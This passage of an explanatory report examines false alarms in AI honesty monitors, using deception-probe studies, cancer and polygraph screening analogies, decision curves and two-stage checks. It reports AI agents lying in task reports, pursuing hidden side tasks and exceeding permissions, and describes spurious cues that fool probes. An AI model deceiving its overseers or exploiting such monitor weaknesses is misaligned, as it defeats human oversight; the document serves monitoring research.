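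Even a correct calculation holds only for the kind of output in the calibration set. Cooney and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on answers to everyday requests, then used them on questions about hidden behaviour. The Apollo-style probe and the probe on "did you lie?" both had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, but the first had a gap of 4 points and the second a gap of 30. Under the normal model, a monitor with that AUROC would have a gap of about 8 points at a true FPR of 1%, and would need an FPR of about 13% to reach 30 points. The second probe may therefore have raised many more false alarms on these questions than on everyday chat, although an unusually shaped ROC curve could also explain the difference.

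The false-alarm rate can also vary by model. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models 160 questions about hidden behaviours that they didn't have. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 31 cases (19%), Qwen3.6-27B in 4 and Qwen3.5-27B in 1. Simply asking a model whether it is hiding something would therefore give a tolerable false-alarm rate with the Qwen models, but far too many false alarms with Llama.

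A probe may also respond to something that only happened to accompany lies in its training data. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier probes flag responses that aren't deceptive, and proposes choosing the training instructions to match particular kinds of deception. When Cooney and colleagues tried this more varied training data, balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for one Qwen model but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for another.

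von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such accidental cues in eight earlier probes. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a character's false statement as a lie if the normal assistant would contradict it. This is broader than the definition used here, since a user who asks for a flat-earther expects false statements. But the study also tested something that matters under either definition, which is how the probes score a true statement in an unusual setting.

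Most of the probes did well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. However, every false answer in that test came with instructions to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. When the researchers put the same instructions before the true answers, the AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.86 to 0.44 for the Apollo-style probe and from 0.90 to 0.33 for the probe on "did you lie?". An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate true answers as more likely to be lies than false answers.

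One of the cues was whether the model followed instructions. In another test, the model had to solve a simple sum and put the answer in square brackets. The test compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. The Apollo-style probe had an AUROC of 0.17 and the "did you lie?" probe 0.14, so both usually rated the correct but disobedient answer as more suspicious.

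This could be a serious problem for an honesty monitor. If a company instructs a sales assistant to hide a defect and the assistant discloses it anyway, its answer is honest but disobedient. A probe that confuses disobedience with lying would flag the answer, and steering might then damage it. The monitor would be most likely to raise false alarms where honesty is most valuable, though the study didn't test this case.

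von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included true answers that broke an instruction. Its AUROC was 0.98 with the characters' instructions in place and 1.00 on the obedience test. That is encouraging, but they had designed the training data to remove the cues they were testing for. On another model, Gemma 4, the probe on "did you lie?" passed all three of their tests for specific cues almost perfectly and still had an AUROC of only 0.17 when true answers followed a character's instructions. Some other cue, which the researchers haven't identified, must be misleading it.

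Sarcasm, games and lies that a model is only translating can also set off detectors, and a calibration set of everyday requests contains few of these. The simplest precaution is to calibrate on honest outputs from the deployment itself, including any fiction, role play and honest answers given against instructions that its users elicit.

Wrong labels limit how low a measured FPR can be. If 1% of the outputs labelled honest are really lies, and the monitor catches 70% of them, they add 0.7 percentage points to the measured FPR. Some test sets have much worse labels. When Cooney and colleagues had a model check the labels in a published test with harmful questions, its labels differed for 13% of the outputs marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies. An operator should have someone read the outputs that were labelled honest but flagged by the monitor before trusting a low FPR or rejecting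 a monitor for a high one.

### False alarms per step and per run

An agent may take dozens of steps in one run, and each gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If the per-step FPR is f and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Steps in the run | False alarm somewhere, 1% per step | False alarm somewhere, 0.1% per step |
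|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

To keep the chance of a false alarm in a 50-step run at 1%, the per-step FPR would have to be about 0.02%, or one step in 5,000. The BashArena runs averaged about 40 to 94 steps, depending on the agent, so a per-step FPR of 1% could cause a false alarm in a third to more than half of the honest runs.

Steps in the same run are not independent. If an unusual task makes the monitor suspicious at one step, it will probably do so again at the next, so the false alarms will be concentrated in fewer runs. The AgentDecept figures suggest that this effect can be large. At the threshold that flagged 1% of honest turns, independent false alarms would affect about 15% of honest runs, since the runs averaged 16 turns. But if the AUROC of 0.979 describes whole runs, as the reported sample sizes suggest, no more than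 about 2.6% of honest runs can have scored above that threshold. The probe missed 81% of the deceptive runs there, and each honest run above the threshold lowers the AUROC by outscoring all of those missed runs.

If an operator steers the rest of a run after the first alarm, as in the download experiment, both the TPR and the FPR should be measured per run. With the AgentDecept probe's TPR of 19% and that experiment's steering rates, steering breaks even at a prevalence of 2.5% if the per-run FPR is 1%, about 6% if it is 2.6%, and 28% if it is 15%. Reporting the TPR per run but the FPR per turn, as Zhang and colleagues do, can therefore make a monitor look better than it is. If the system blocks or rewrites single replies, both rates should be measured per reply.

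Calibrating on whole runs avoids guessing how the alarms cluster. The operator takes the highest score from each honest run and sets the threshold so that 1% of these scores exceed it. This threshold will be higher than one set on single steps, but a lie that continues over many steps gives the monitor several chances to catch it.

A more specific question can reduce false alarms in long runs. On BashArena, asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not request produced too many false alarms, so Hollinsworth and colleagues instead asked whether it had worked towards a hidden side task. This raised the AUROC of almost every probe, by up to 0.12. But they knew the misconduct would be a hidden side task, and an operator who doesn't know what to expect can't ask such a precise question.

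### How many honest outputs a test needs

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the FPR is zero. If the true FPR is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent honest outputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the FPR is below f, the operator needs to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/f outputs.

| False alarms in the test | Honest outputs needed to show an FPR below 1% | Honest outputs needed to show an FPR below 0.1% |
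|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

It is wise to collect more than the minimum. A monitor with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit in the last column, would still have a 78% chance of failing a test that allows no false alarms in 3,000 outputs.

The outputs must also be independent. If false alarms cluster within runs, 3,000 steps from 60 runs are closer to 60 independent observations than to 3,000. AgentDecept's probe test had 295 runs without false claims, so even if the probe had raised no false alarms on them, the test would have shown only that the FPR per run was below about 1%. The SHADE-Arena test has about 17,000 honest steps for Qwen3.5-397B, but they come from at most 700 runs in 14 scenarios, and a new scenario could produce false alarms that none of these did.

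Outputs used to set a threshold can't also provide an independent test of its FPR. Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 10 of 1,000 honest outputs score above it. The true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, and only fresh outputs can narrow that range. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on the same honest steps they used to set their thresholds, so their FPR is 1% because they chose the thresholds to make it 1%. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but it doesn't predict how often one will raise a false alarm on future traffic.

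## What do medical and security screening show about the costs of false alarms?

Cancer screening tests large numbers of people who mostly don't have cancer, and a positive result can lead to procedures that injure a healthy person. Similarly, an operator who steers a model whenever an honesty monitor raises an alarm risks damaging honest answers. Health economists have established methods for weighing the injuries from screening against its benefits, and in March 2026 the UK's screening advisers rejected prostate screening for most men largely because of such injuries. Lie-detector tests for government employees also produce false alarms, which are harder to correct because no better test exists to clear people who are wrongly accused.

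### Costing a screening programme

Economists cost a screening programme by estimating what would happen to everyone it invites, with and without the programme. The Sheffield Centre for Health and Related Research built a computer simulation of prostate cancer screening for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers. The screening test measures a protein in the blood called PSA (prostate-specific antigen). In the simulation, men with a raised level have an MRI scan. If the scan looks suspicious, doctors offer a biopsy, which removes small samples of the prostate. Men diagnosed with cancer then have either treatment, such as surgery or radiotherapy, or regular check-ups, known as active surveillance.

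The UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) lists the costs, which include invitations, blood tests, scans, biopsies, treatment, check-ups and end-of-life care. The simulation measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in perfect health counts as one QALY, and a year with unpleasant symptoms might count as three quarters. A biopsy lowers a man's quality of life temporarily. A cancer diagnosis also lowers it, even if the cancer would never have harmed him. The result for each programme is

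net monetary benefit = (QALYs gained × £20,000) − extra cost

where £20,000 is the most that the committee considers reasonable to pay for one QALY. For example, a programme that gained an average of 0.004 QALYs per man and cost an extra £70 would have a net benefit of £80 − £70 = £10 per man.

The simulation compares each programme with usual care, in which some men already ask their doctor for a PSA test and others seek help because of symptoms. The value of a repair in the earlier net-value formula should likewise be the improvement over what would happen without the honesty monitor, because repairing a lie that the user would have noticed anyway adds little.

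### Prostate screening in numbers

The table gives two sets of official figures for 1,000 men who have a PSA test. The first comes from an infographic by the UK National Screening Committee and Cancer Research UK, and relies mainly on a Swedish trial of men aged 50 to 60. The second is converted from figures in the UK National Screening Committee's *Cost-effectiveness of Prostate Cancer Screening for Men of Average and High Risk* (2026), the full report on the simulation of screening men in England at 58 and again at 60.

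| Per 1,000 men tested | Infographic | Simulation for England |
|---|---|---|
| Raised PSA | about 100 | 174 |
| Suspicious MRI scan | 34 | 97 |
| Biopsy | 34 | 82 |
| Cancer found | 28 | 26 |
| Biopsy but no cancer found | 6 | 56 |

The expected number of cancers is about the same in both sources, but nine times as many men have an unnecessary biopsy in the simulation. This is because more men in the simulation have a raised PSA and the scan clears a smaller share of them. The harm from false alarms therefore depends as much on the follow-up as on the first test.

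A biopsy can cause bleeding, infection, pain and difficulty urinating, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2025). Treatment does longer-lasting damage. Of the 28 men diagnosed in the committee's infographic, up to 20 have a cancer that would never have harmed them or that seemed more serious than it was, and 12 of these get treatment they don't need. Five years after surgery, almost 20% of men leak urine and 50% have erection problems. After radiotherapy, almost 40% have erection problems and around 5% have bowel problems.

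In return, optimistic estimates suggest that screening saves up to two lives per 1,000 men. Bennett, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*, reviewed four large randomised trials and one cohort study. They found about one fewer death from prostate cancer over 9.5 to 22 years per 1,000 people invited to screening, and rated the evidence as low quality.

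Doctors call the discovery of a harmless cancer overdiagnosis. The cancer is real and the test was right to flag it, so this isn't a false alarm in the usual sense. Some of the honest runs that the detector flagged in the download experiment may be similar, if the model was close to deceiving but would not have done so. A lie that nobody would have relied on may be another example. In both cases, steering can do harm and has little or nothing to correct, yet flagging the harmless lie would count as a success in the TPR.

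The number of cancers found is also a poor measure of benefit. Even on the optimistic figures, only about 7% of the diagnoses save a life. An operator makes the same mistake by reporting how many lies a monitor caught but not how many the intervention repaired.

In the simulation, a single test has a net benefit of £11 per man at age 60, −£14 at 50 and −£128 at 72. The overdiagnosed share of the cancers found by screening rises from 28% at 50 to 87% at 72, because older men are more likely to die of something else first. Screening at both 58 and 60 has a net benefit of about £3 per man. Over 15 years, it would lead to 4,618 extra diagnoses and prevent 153 to 240 prostate cancer deaths among roughly 396,000 men invited, or 19 to 30 extra diagnoses per death prevented.

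These small positive results depend on the assumptions. When the researchers cut men's quality-of-life scores after a diagnosis by a further fifth, the net benefit became strongly negative. It was also negative at every age when they adjusted survival rates to match recorded deaths more closely. The harm from a corrupted answer is at least as uncertain as the harm from a diagnosis, so an operator should also distrust a small positive net value.

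The charity Prostate Cancer Research disputes the simulation in *Decision to deny prostate cancer screening based on flawed economic model*. It cites six studies of more than 62,000 men and argues that modern care, which relies on MRI scans, leads to much less overdiagnosis. The Sheffield researchers reply that other well-tested simulations give similar rates. The committee adds that its figures almost exactly match 23 years of results from a large European trial. But that trial began long before MRI scans became routine, so the match doesn't fully answer the charity's objection.

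The UK National Screening Committee's final recommendation, in *Prostate cancer* (2026), is against screening the whole population. The committee recommends a PSA test every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers. These men are more likely to develop prostate cancer, and their cancers tend to be more aggressive. The draft recommendation also included men with BRCA1 variants, but data submitted during the consultation suggested that their risk was no higher than average. Ministers in England have agreed to the targeted programme, according to the government's *Equality impact assessment*. The committee kept an imperfect test but limited it to men in whom the disease is more common, much as an operator might steer a model only in the kinds of task where lies are common.

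### Net benefit and decision curves

A full simulation takes years of work. Vickers and Elkin introduced a much simpler calculation in 2006, which needs only the test results and one judgement about costs:

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × pt/(1 − pt)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The probability of disease at which this doctor would act, pt, is therefore 10%. Each unnecessary biopsy is weighted by pt/(1 − pt), which is 1/9, so nine of them cancel out one cancer found.

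In their example, 10% of men with a raised PSA have a dangerous cancer. A second test catches 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Out of 100 men, it gives 4 true positives and 9 false positives, so the net benefit is 4 − 9/9 = 3 per 100. This is as good as finding three cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy would find all 10 cancers but cause 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of 10 − 90/9 = 0. Giving nobody a biopsy also has a net benefit of 0, so this doctor should use the test.

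A doctor who worries more about missing a cancer might choose a pt of 5%. Then the test has a net benefit of 3.5 per 100 and a biopsy for everyone has 5.3, so the test isn't worth using. A decision curve plots the net benefit of the test, of "treat all" and of "treat none" across a range of pt values, so people with different priorities can each find their best choice.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a test beats "treat none" if its PPV is higher than pt, and beats "treat all" if the disease rate among the people it clears is lower than pt. In the example, 4 of the 13 men flagged have a dangerous cancer (31%), as do 6 of the 87 men cleared (7%). The test is therefore the best of the three choices for any pt between 7% and 31%.

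For an honesty monitor, "treat all" means intervening on every output and "treat none" means never intervening. pt is the chance of a lie above which intervening is worthwhile. It already reflects how often the intervention works and how often it backfires. Vickers and colleagues apply the same reasoning to medicines. If a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect, it is worth taking only for patients whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, the minimum risk falls to 5%.

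The next table applies this to 10,000 outputs, 200 of which are lies. As in earlier examples, the monitor has a TPR of 56% and an FPR of 1%, so it flags 112 lies and 98 honest outputs. The interventions are also the same, and a corrupted answer counts as much as a repaired lie. The unit of the score is one flagged lie, and never intervening scores zero.

| Intervention | pt | Intervene always | Intervene when the monitor flags |
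|---|---|---|---|
| Human review (invented rates) | 1.1% | +90 | +111 |
| Revision, OLMo-3.1-32B | 6.4% | −474 | +105 |
| Revision, Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5% | −1,326 | +97 |
| Steering, Qwen3-14B | 32.6% | −4,538 | +65 |

For steering, +65 is equivalent to treating 65 lies and no honest outputs. Steering repairs 56% of the lies it treats, so this equals about 36 repairs, the same net value the earlier formula gave. The "always" figures for revision and steering are rough, especially for steering, because Li and colleagues steered only flagged runs, and unflagged honest runs may be harder to corrupt.

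Intervening on every answer is better than never intervening only if the prevalence is higher than pt. Zhang's results fit this. Llama-3.1-70B got 11% of its BoolQ answers wrong at first, a little below the break-even point of 13.5%, and revising all its answers lowered its accuracy.

At this threshold, 53% of the monitor's alarms are correct, and 0.9% of the outputs it passes are lies. Using the monitor is therefore better than both alternatives for any pt between 0.9% and 53%, a range that includes the pt of all four interventions. But if a corrupted answer were three times as bad as an unrepaired lie, pt for steering would rise to 59%, and never steering would be better than steering at this threshold. A stricter threshold might still be worthwhile. In a full decision curve for a monitor that outputs probabilities, the alarm threshold changes with pt.

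The formula can also include the burden of running the test. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking clinicians how many people they would give a perfect test to find one case. An operator willing to run an expensive judge model on 1,000 outputs to find one lie would subtract 1/1,000 from the net benefit, or 10 from each figure in the last column. The deduction would be much smaller for a probe that reuses the model's own activations.

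### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed the polygraph's use for screening staff at the US Department of Energy's laboratories. It calculated the results of testing a hypothetical 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, at two thresholds.

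| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The strict threshold misses most of the spies. It classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. The loose threshold catches six more spies, but 1,559 more loyal employees fail, or about 260 for each extra spy.

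Doing 260 checks to find a spy may be reasonable if failing the test leads only to a discreet background check, but few employers would accept it if the people who failed lost their jobs. The council advised agencies that used polygraph screening at all to treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee.

These figures assume an accuracy index (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.90. That is generous, since the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies and expected real screening to be less accurate. All 57 studies it used for its estimates concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. In security screening, the examiner has no specific incident to ask about and must ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information. Even an honest person may be unsure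 how to answer. Tests of honesty monitors have a similar weakness because they mostly use instructed lies.

The council called the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak" and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. It also warned that too much confidence in the test could lead agencies to relax other precautions. It accepted that screening might deter spies or prompt confessions, but this depends on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does.

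The number of people the Department of Energy screened later fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At the loose threshold's false positive rate of 16%, the number of loyal employees who fail would drop from about 3,200 to between 320 and 400. Screening fewer people makes a failed test more likely to be correct only if spies are more common among those still screened than among those no longer screened.

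Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the US Defense Department had been preparing AI tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Scientists, national security lawyers and AI auditors objected that such methods lack scientific support and would compound errors. The responsible agency then said that its current polygraph research doesn't use large language models or analyse voices or facial expressions, but it did not address other AI models for finding patterns of deceptive speech.

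### Limits of the comparison

In medicine, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without screening. A man whose treatment succeeds may have been cured of a dangerous cancer or treated for a harmless one, and his doctor can't tell which. Researchers therefore estimate overdiagnosis from groups:

overdiagnosis rate = (cancers diagnosed with screening − cancers diagnosed without it) / cancers found by screening

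This is one reason the committee and the charity can disagree so widely. Li and colleagues, by contrast, ran the same tasks with and without steering and could identify the 13 honest runs that steering turned deceptive. When a model's output is partly random, each task needs several runs with steering and several without. That is still far easier than a 23-year trial, so an operator has much less excuse than a health service for not knowing how much harm an intervention does.

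Steering can also be reversed if the operator keeps the original answer, unlike surgery to remove a prostate. Suppose a later check restored the original in half of the cases where steering had corrupted it, and never restored a lie. The corruption rate would fall from 27% to about 14%, and the minimum probability of a lie that would justify steering would fall from 33% to 19%. But keeping the original helps only if a check can show that it was better and the user hasn't already acted on the altered answer. It may also be too late to restore the original if a steered agent has already sent a false report or deleted a file.

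Patients also have more say over screening than users have over a monitor. Vickers and colleagues expect pt to vary between patients, since a young parent might accept more biopsies than an older man. Men can decline the test altogether, and the UK simulation assumes that only 36% of those invited take it. A monitor's operator usually sets one threshold for everyone, and users may not know it exists.

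Unlike tumours, which don't change in response to screening, spies may learn to beat a polygraph, and the council worried that the most dangerous spies would have the strongest incentive to do so. A language model is more like a spy in this respect, because further training can change both how often it lies and how its lies register on a monitor. An operator's figures may therefore be out of date by the next model, whereas the UK committee can wait until 2029 or 2030 to finish its next review of prostate screening.

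Medicine also has better ways to confirm an alarm. A biopsy can usually establish whether a man has cancer, even if it can't always show whether the cancer is dangerous. The council found that doctors screening for rare conditions either have a test far more accurate than the polygraph or can follow a positive result with a better test, which is usually more invasive or expensive. It knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph. Honesty monitors fall between the two, since a log can confirm some lies, such as those about a failed download, but not others.

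## When should an alarm lead to a second check instead of an immediate change?

In the calculations so far, the operator either intervened on an output or left it alone. The operator can also escalate, which means passing a flagged output through further checks before using a stronger intervention. Escalation makes most sense when the intervention often damages honest answers, provided that the second check takes few resources and doesn't repeat the first one's errors.

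### Two thresholds and three zones

Doctors face a similar choice when a treatment carries risks and a test could show whether the patient needs it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor treats without further testing. Between the two, the doctor orders the test and treats only if it is positive.

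A test is worth doing only if the result could change the decision. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* illustrates this with HIV patients in Uganda who may have tuberculosis. If a patient is very likely to have it, treatment is justified even after a negative result, so the doctor should start treatment without the test. Testing may also be unnecessary when a disease is very unlikely. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a testing threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Patients whose probability is below that threshold could potentially skip the formal evaluation.

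For an honesty monitor, let q be the chance that an output is a lie, given the first monitor's score. Intervening gains B = rL − I on average if the output is a lie, and loses H = kC + I if it is honest, where r, k, L, C and I have the same meanings as before. Suppose a second check confirms a share s of lies, wrongly confirms a share f of honest outputs, and costs T each time. Leaving the output alone has a value of zero. The other two choices are worth

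intervene at once: qB − (1 − q)H

check, then intervene only if the check confirms the alarm: qsB − (1 − q)fH − T

The testing threshold is the value of q at which checking is worth exactly as much as doing nothing:

testing threshold = (fH + T) / (sB + fH)

The test-treatment threshold is the value at which checking and intervening at once are worth the same:

test-treatment threshold = [(1 − f)H − T] / [(1 − s)B + (1 − f)H]

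The table applies this to steering, using the repair and corruption rates from the download experiment (56% and 27%). It gives a repair and a corruption equal weight and leaves out any other downside of steering. The second check is hypothetical and confirms the alarm for 90% of lies and 10% of honest outputs.

| Cost of a second check, as a share of the value of a repair | Leave alone below | Steer at once above |
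|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 81% |
| 1% | 7% | 78% |
| 5% | 15% | 65% |
| 10% | 24% | 48% |

Without a second check, steering was worthwhile above 33%. *The threshold model revisited* writes this single threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), and the benefit of steering a lie here is about 2.1 times the harm of steering an honest output. A second check that takes no resources replaces the 33% threshold with two thresholds, 5% and 81%. As the check takes more resources, the two thresholds move closer together, and they meet when those resources are worth about 15% of the value of a repair. Beyond that, the operator should go back to a single threshold.

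*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* shows that both thresholds can also be calculated from the single threshold and the test's likelihood ratios. The invented check confirms 90% of alarms on lies and 10% of alarms on honest answers, so it multiplies the odds of a lie by 9 if it confirms the alarm and divides them by 9 if it doesn't. A confirmation raises a 5% chance of a lie to about 33%, the single threshold, and a failure to confirm lowers an 81% chance to about the same level. Outside the range from 5% to 81%, the check can't change the decision, however little effort it takes.

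The range is much narrower for a gentle intervention. When OLMo-3.1-32B revised its answers, it fixed 20.7% of the wrong ones and overturned 1.4% of the right ones. At those rates, if the effort of a second check is counted as 1% of the value of a repair, checking is the best choice only between about 6% and 8%. Revision does so little damage that the operator might as well use a single threshold.

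Pauker and Kassirer's model also includes the risk of the test itself. Scoring a stored answer with a probe carries almost no risk to that answer. Asking the AI model a follow-up question can harm the answer if the question becomes part of the conversation, because "Are you sure?" made some models abandon correct answers. The operator should ask such questions in a copy of the conversation and discard the copy afterwards.

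### Two checks in series

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 200 contain a lie. The first monitor, set to the Youden point from the earlier threshold table, has a TPR of 89% and an FPR of 10.8%, so it flags 178 lies and about 1,058 honest runs. If the second check's errors are independent of the first monitor's, running it on these roughly 1,240 runs flags 160 of the lies and 106 of the honest runs again.

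| When the operator steers | Lies steered | Honest runs steered | Repairs | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first monitor raises an alarm | 178 | 1,058 | 100 | 286 |
| Both raise an alarm | 160 | 106 | 90 | 29 |
| Either raises an alarm | 198 | 1,933 | 111 | 523 |

Requiring both alarms before steering gives up 10 repairs but avoids about 257 corruptions. Steering on either alarm gains 11 repairs but causes 237 more corruptions, so acting on either alarm suits only an intervention that leaves honest answers intact, such as logging.

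If the operator steers a run only when both alarms fire, the order of the checks affects how much computing power they use but not which runs get steered. A probe that reuses the model's activations needs very little computing power, so it can score every run, and a more demanding judge model can read only the 12% that the probe flags. If the judge needs as much computing power as the agent, this adds about 12% to the total, whereas judging every run would double it.

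The Youden point is still a poor choice for the first threshold. The next table compares it with the thresholds from Pauker and Kassirer's model, using the same normally distributed scores as before (an AUROC of 0.96). The net value is what remains after subtracting 1% of the value of a repair for each check.

| Arrangement | Second checks | Repairs | Corruptions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
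| No second check, Youden point | 0 | 100 | 286 | −186 |
| No second check, best single threshold | 0 | 54 | 16 | +38 |
| Second check on every alarm at the Youden point | 1,240 | 90 | 29 | +49 |
| Leave alone below 7%, steer at once above 78% | 490 | 79 | 11 | +63 |

In the last row, the first monitor's FPR is 3.9%. That is lower than at the Youden point but more than six times the FPR at the best threshold without a second check (0.6%). With a second check, the operator can catch many more lies at the first stage, because most false alarms no longer lead to steering.

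Immediately steering runs that score above 78% adds very little to this result, because only about 44 runs score that high and sending them through the second check too would lower the net value by less than 2. The 78% threshold also makes sense only if the highest scores are the most trustworthy, which is false if a monitor gives its highest scores to fiction or sarcasm. An operator who isn't sure that the highest scores are the most trustworthy should check every flagged run before steering it.

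A yes-or-no rule also wastes information, because it treats a run that barely triggers both alarms like one that scores very high on both. The operator could instead combine the two scores and apply one threshold to the combined score. If both monitors scored every run, their errors were independent and their scores followed the normal model, this would give about 91 repairs and 10 corruptions. The second monitor would have to score more runs, but the operator could keep most of the benefit by combining scores only for runs that pass the first threshold.

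### When both checks make the same errors

The figure of 29 corruptions holds only if the second check confirms just 10% of the first monitor's false alarms. A check can have an FPR of 10% on ordinary traffic and a much higher one on the honest runs that the first monitor flags, because whatever triggered the first monitor may also trigger the second check. The table shows what happens in the serial example if the second check confirms more of the false alarms. It leaves out the cost of checking and keeps the number of repairs at 90.

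| Share of first-stage false alarms that the second check repeats | Corruptions | Repairs minus corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 29 | +61 |
| 25% | 72 | +18 |
| 50% | 143 | −53 |
| 93% (the most possible with an overall FPR of 10%) | 265 | −175 |

Above 18%, this arrangement is worse than using the first monitor alone at its best single threshold, and above 31% it is worse than never steering. If the two checks also agree more often on lies, the number of repairs rises slightly, but it can't exceed 100.

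A small group of honest outputs that both monitors wrongly flag is enough to cause this. Suppose 3% of the agent's honest runs are fiction, both monitors flag all of them, and the monitors' errors on other runs are independent. Their overall FPRs are still 10.8% and 10%. But the second monitor now also flags a third of the first monitor's false alarms, and steering corrupts about 95 honest runs while repairing 90 lies.

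The Apollo-style probe and the probe on "did you lie?" both tended to misclassify disobedience as lying. If an operator used one to check the other, an honest disclosure made against instructions could set off both.

A second check is more likely to make different errors if it uses different evidence. If a download fails, software can search the log for the error message and then check whether the agent's report mentions it. A judge model that reads the transcript would have its own weaknesses, but it wouldn't depend on the same directions in the activations as a probe. Anthropic found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier for harmful requests only partly overlapped, and that a weighted average of their scores stopped more attacks than either score alone.

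An operator can measure the overlap in false alarms by running the second check on honest outputs that the first monitor flagged. The operator should also use these outputs to set the second check's threshold, since ordinary traffic would make its false-alarm rate look too low.

### From logging to steering

An operator can usually respond to an alarm in several ways, and each response can have its own threshold. The table lists six responses, from mildest to strongest. The threshold for steering comes from the download experiment, but the costs and accuracies of the other responses are invented. Costs are given as shares of the value of a repair, and the two automatic checks are assumed to be as accurate as the second check above.

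| Response | Effect of a false alarm on an honest answer | Use it if the chance of a lie exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Log the score | None | 0% (log everything) |
| Add a discreet label, such as "not yet checked" | The reader may trust it less | 5%, if a correct label does 20 times as much good as a wrong one does harm |
| Run a second monitor | A short delay | 7%, if it costs 1% |
| Regenerate and compare | A longer delay | 15%, if it costs 5% |
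| Ask a person to review it | A delay that may last hours | 22%, if it costs 20% and the reviewer corrects 90% of lies |
| Steer or replace the answer | It may become false | 33% |

These thresholds apply to the latest estimate, which changes after every check. Suppose the first monitor puts the chance that an answer is a lie at 8%. The software adds the label and runs the second monitor. If the second monitor clears the answer, the chance falls to about 1%, so the software removes the label and releases the answer unchanged. If the second monitor confirms the alarm, the chance rises to about 44%, which is high enough for human review, and for steering if nobody can review the answer in time.

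Although 44% is above the threshold for steering, review is better here. With these invented rates, review is better than steering whenever steering is worthwhile, as long as a review costs less than about 29% of the value of a repair. Steering is therefore mainly useful when reviewers are expensive or too slow.

In a regenerate-and-compare check, the software generates a second answer without showing it to the user and looks for a contradiction between the two. If it finds one, it passes both answers to the next check. The original stays in place, so a bad second answer does no damage. But agreement is weak evidence of honesty, because a model with an incentive to lie may repeat the same lie, and at temperature zero a model would normally produce the same text again.

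The comparison is more informative if the software removes the suspected reason for lying, such as an instruction to sell a product, from the second prompt. If the model then gives the opposite answer to a factual question, Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that as one kind of evidence of what the model believes. The method is harder to use on an agent's report of its work, since the software can't always identify which part of the task gave the agent a reason to lie.

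Before changing an output, the software should save the original and every score it received. Later checks should examine the original, because a reviewer who saw only the steered version couldn't tell whether the original was a lie.

Some decisions can't wait for several checks. When a user reads a chat reply as the model writes it, there is little time even for a second monitor. There is more time with an agent, because software can pause it before an important action, such as sending an email, and let it continue if the check finds no problem. Frequent pauses cause problems of their own, but unlike steering, pausing doesn't change what the agent was going to say.

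Steering also has to begin before the model has finished lying, when any check has less evidence to use. Li and colleagues' detectors did only about as well as chance after an agent's first step, and a second check at that point may be no better, so the operator may have to choose between a reliable check and an early one. For lies in a final report, waiting is usually safe because the software can hold the report until the checks finish.

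### Layered monitoring at AI companies

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a layered system for checking the company's own agents on internal traffic. Activation probes come first, then a model-based reviewer, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and a response by people. The system is meant to detect misaligned or unauthorised behaviour early enough for the responders to step in before an incident escalates. That includes behaviour other than lying, such as an agent openly exceeding its permissions.

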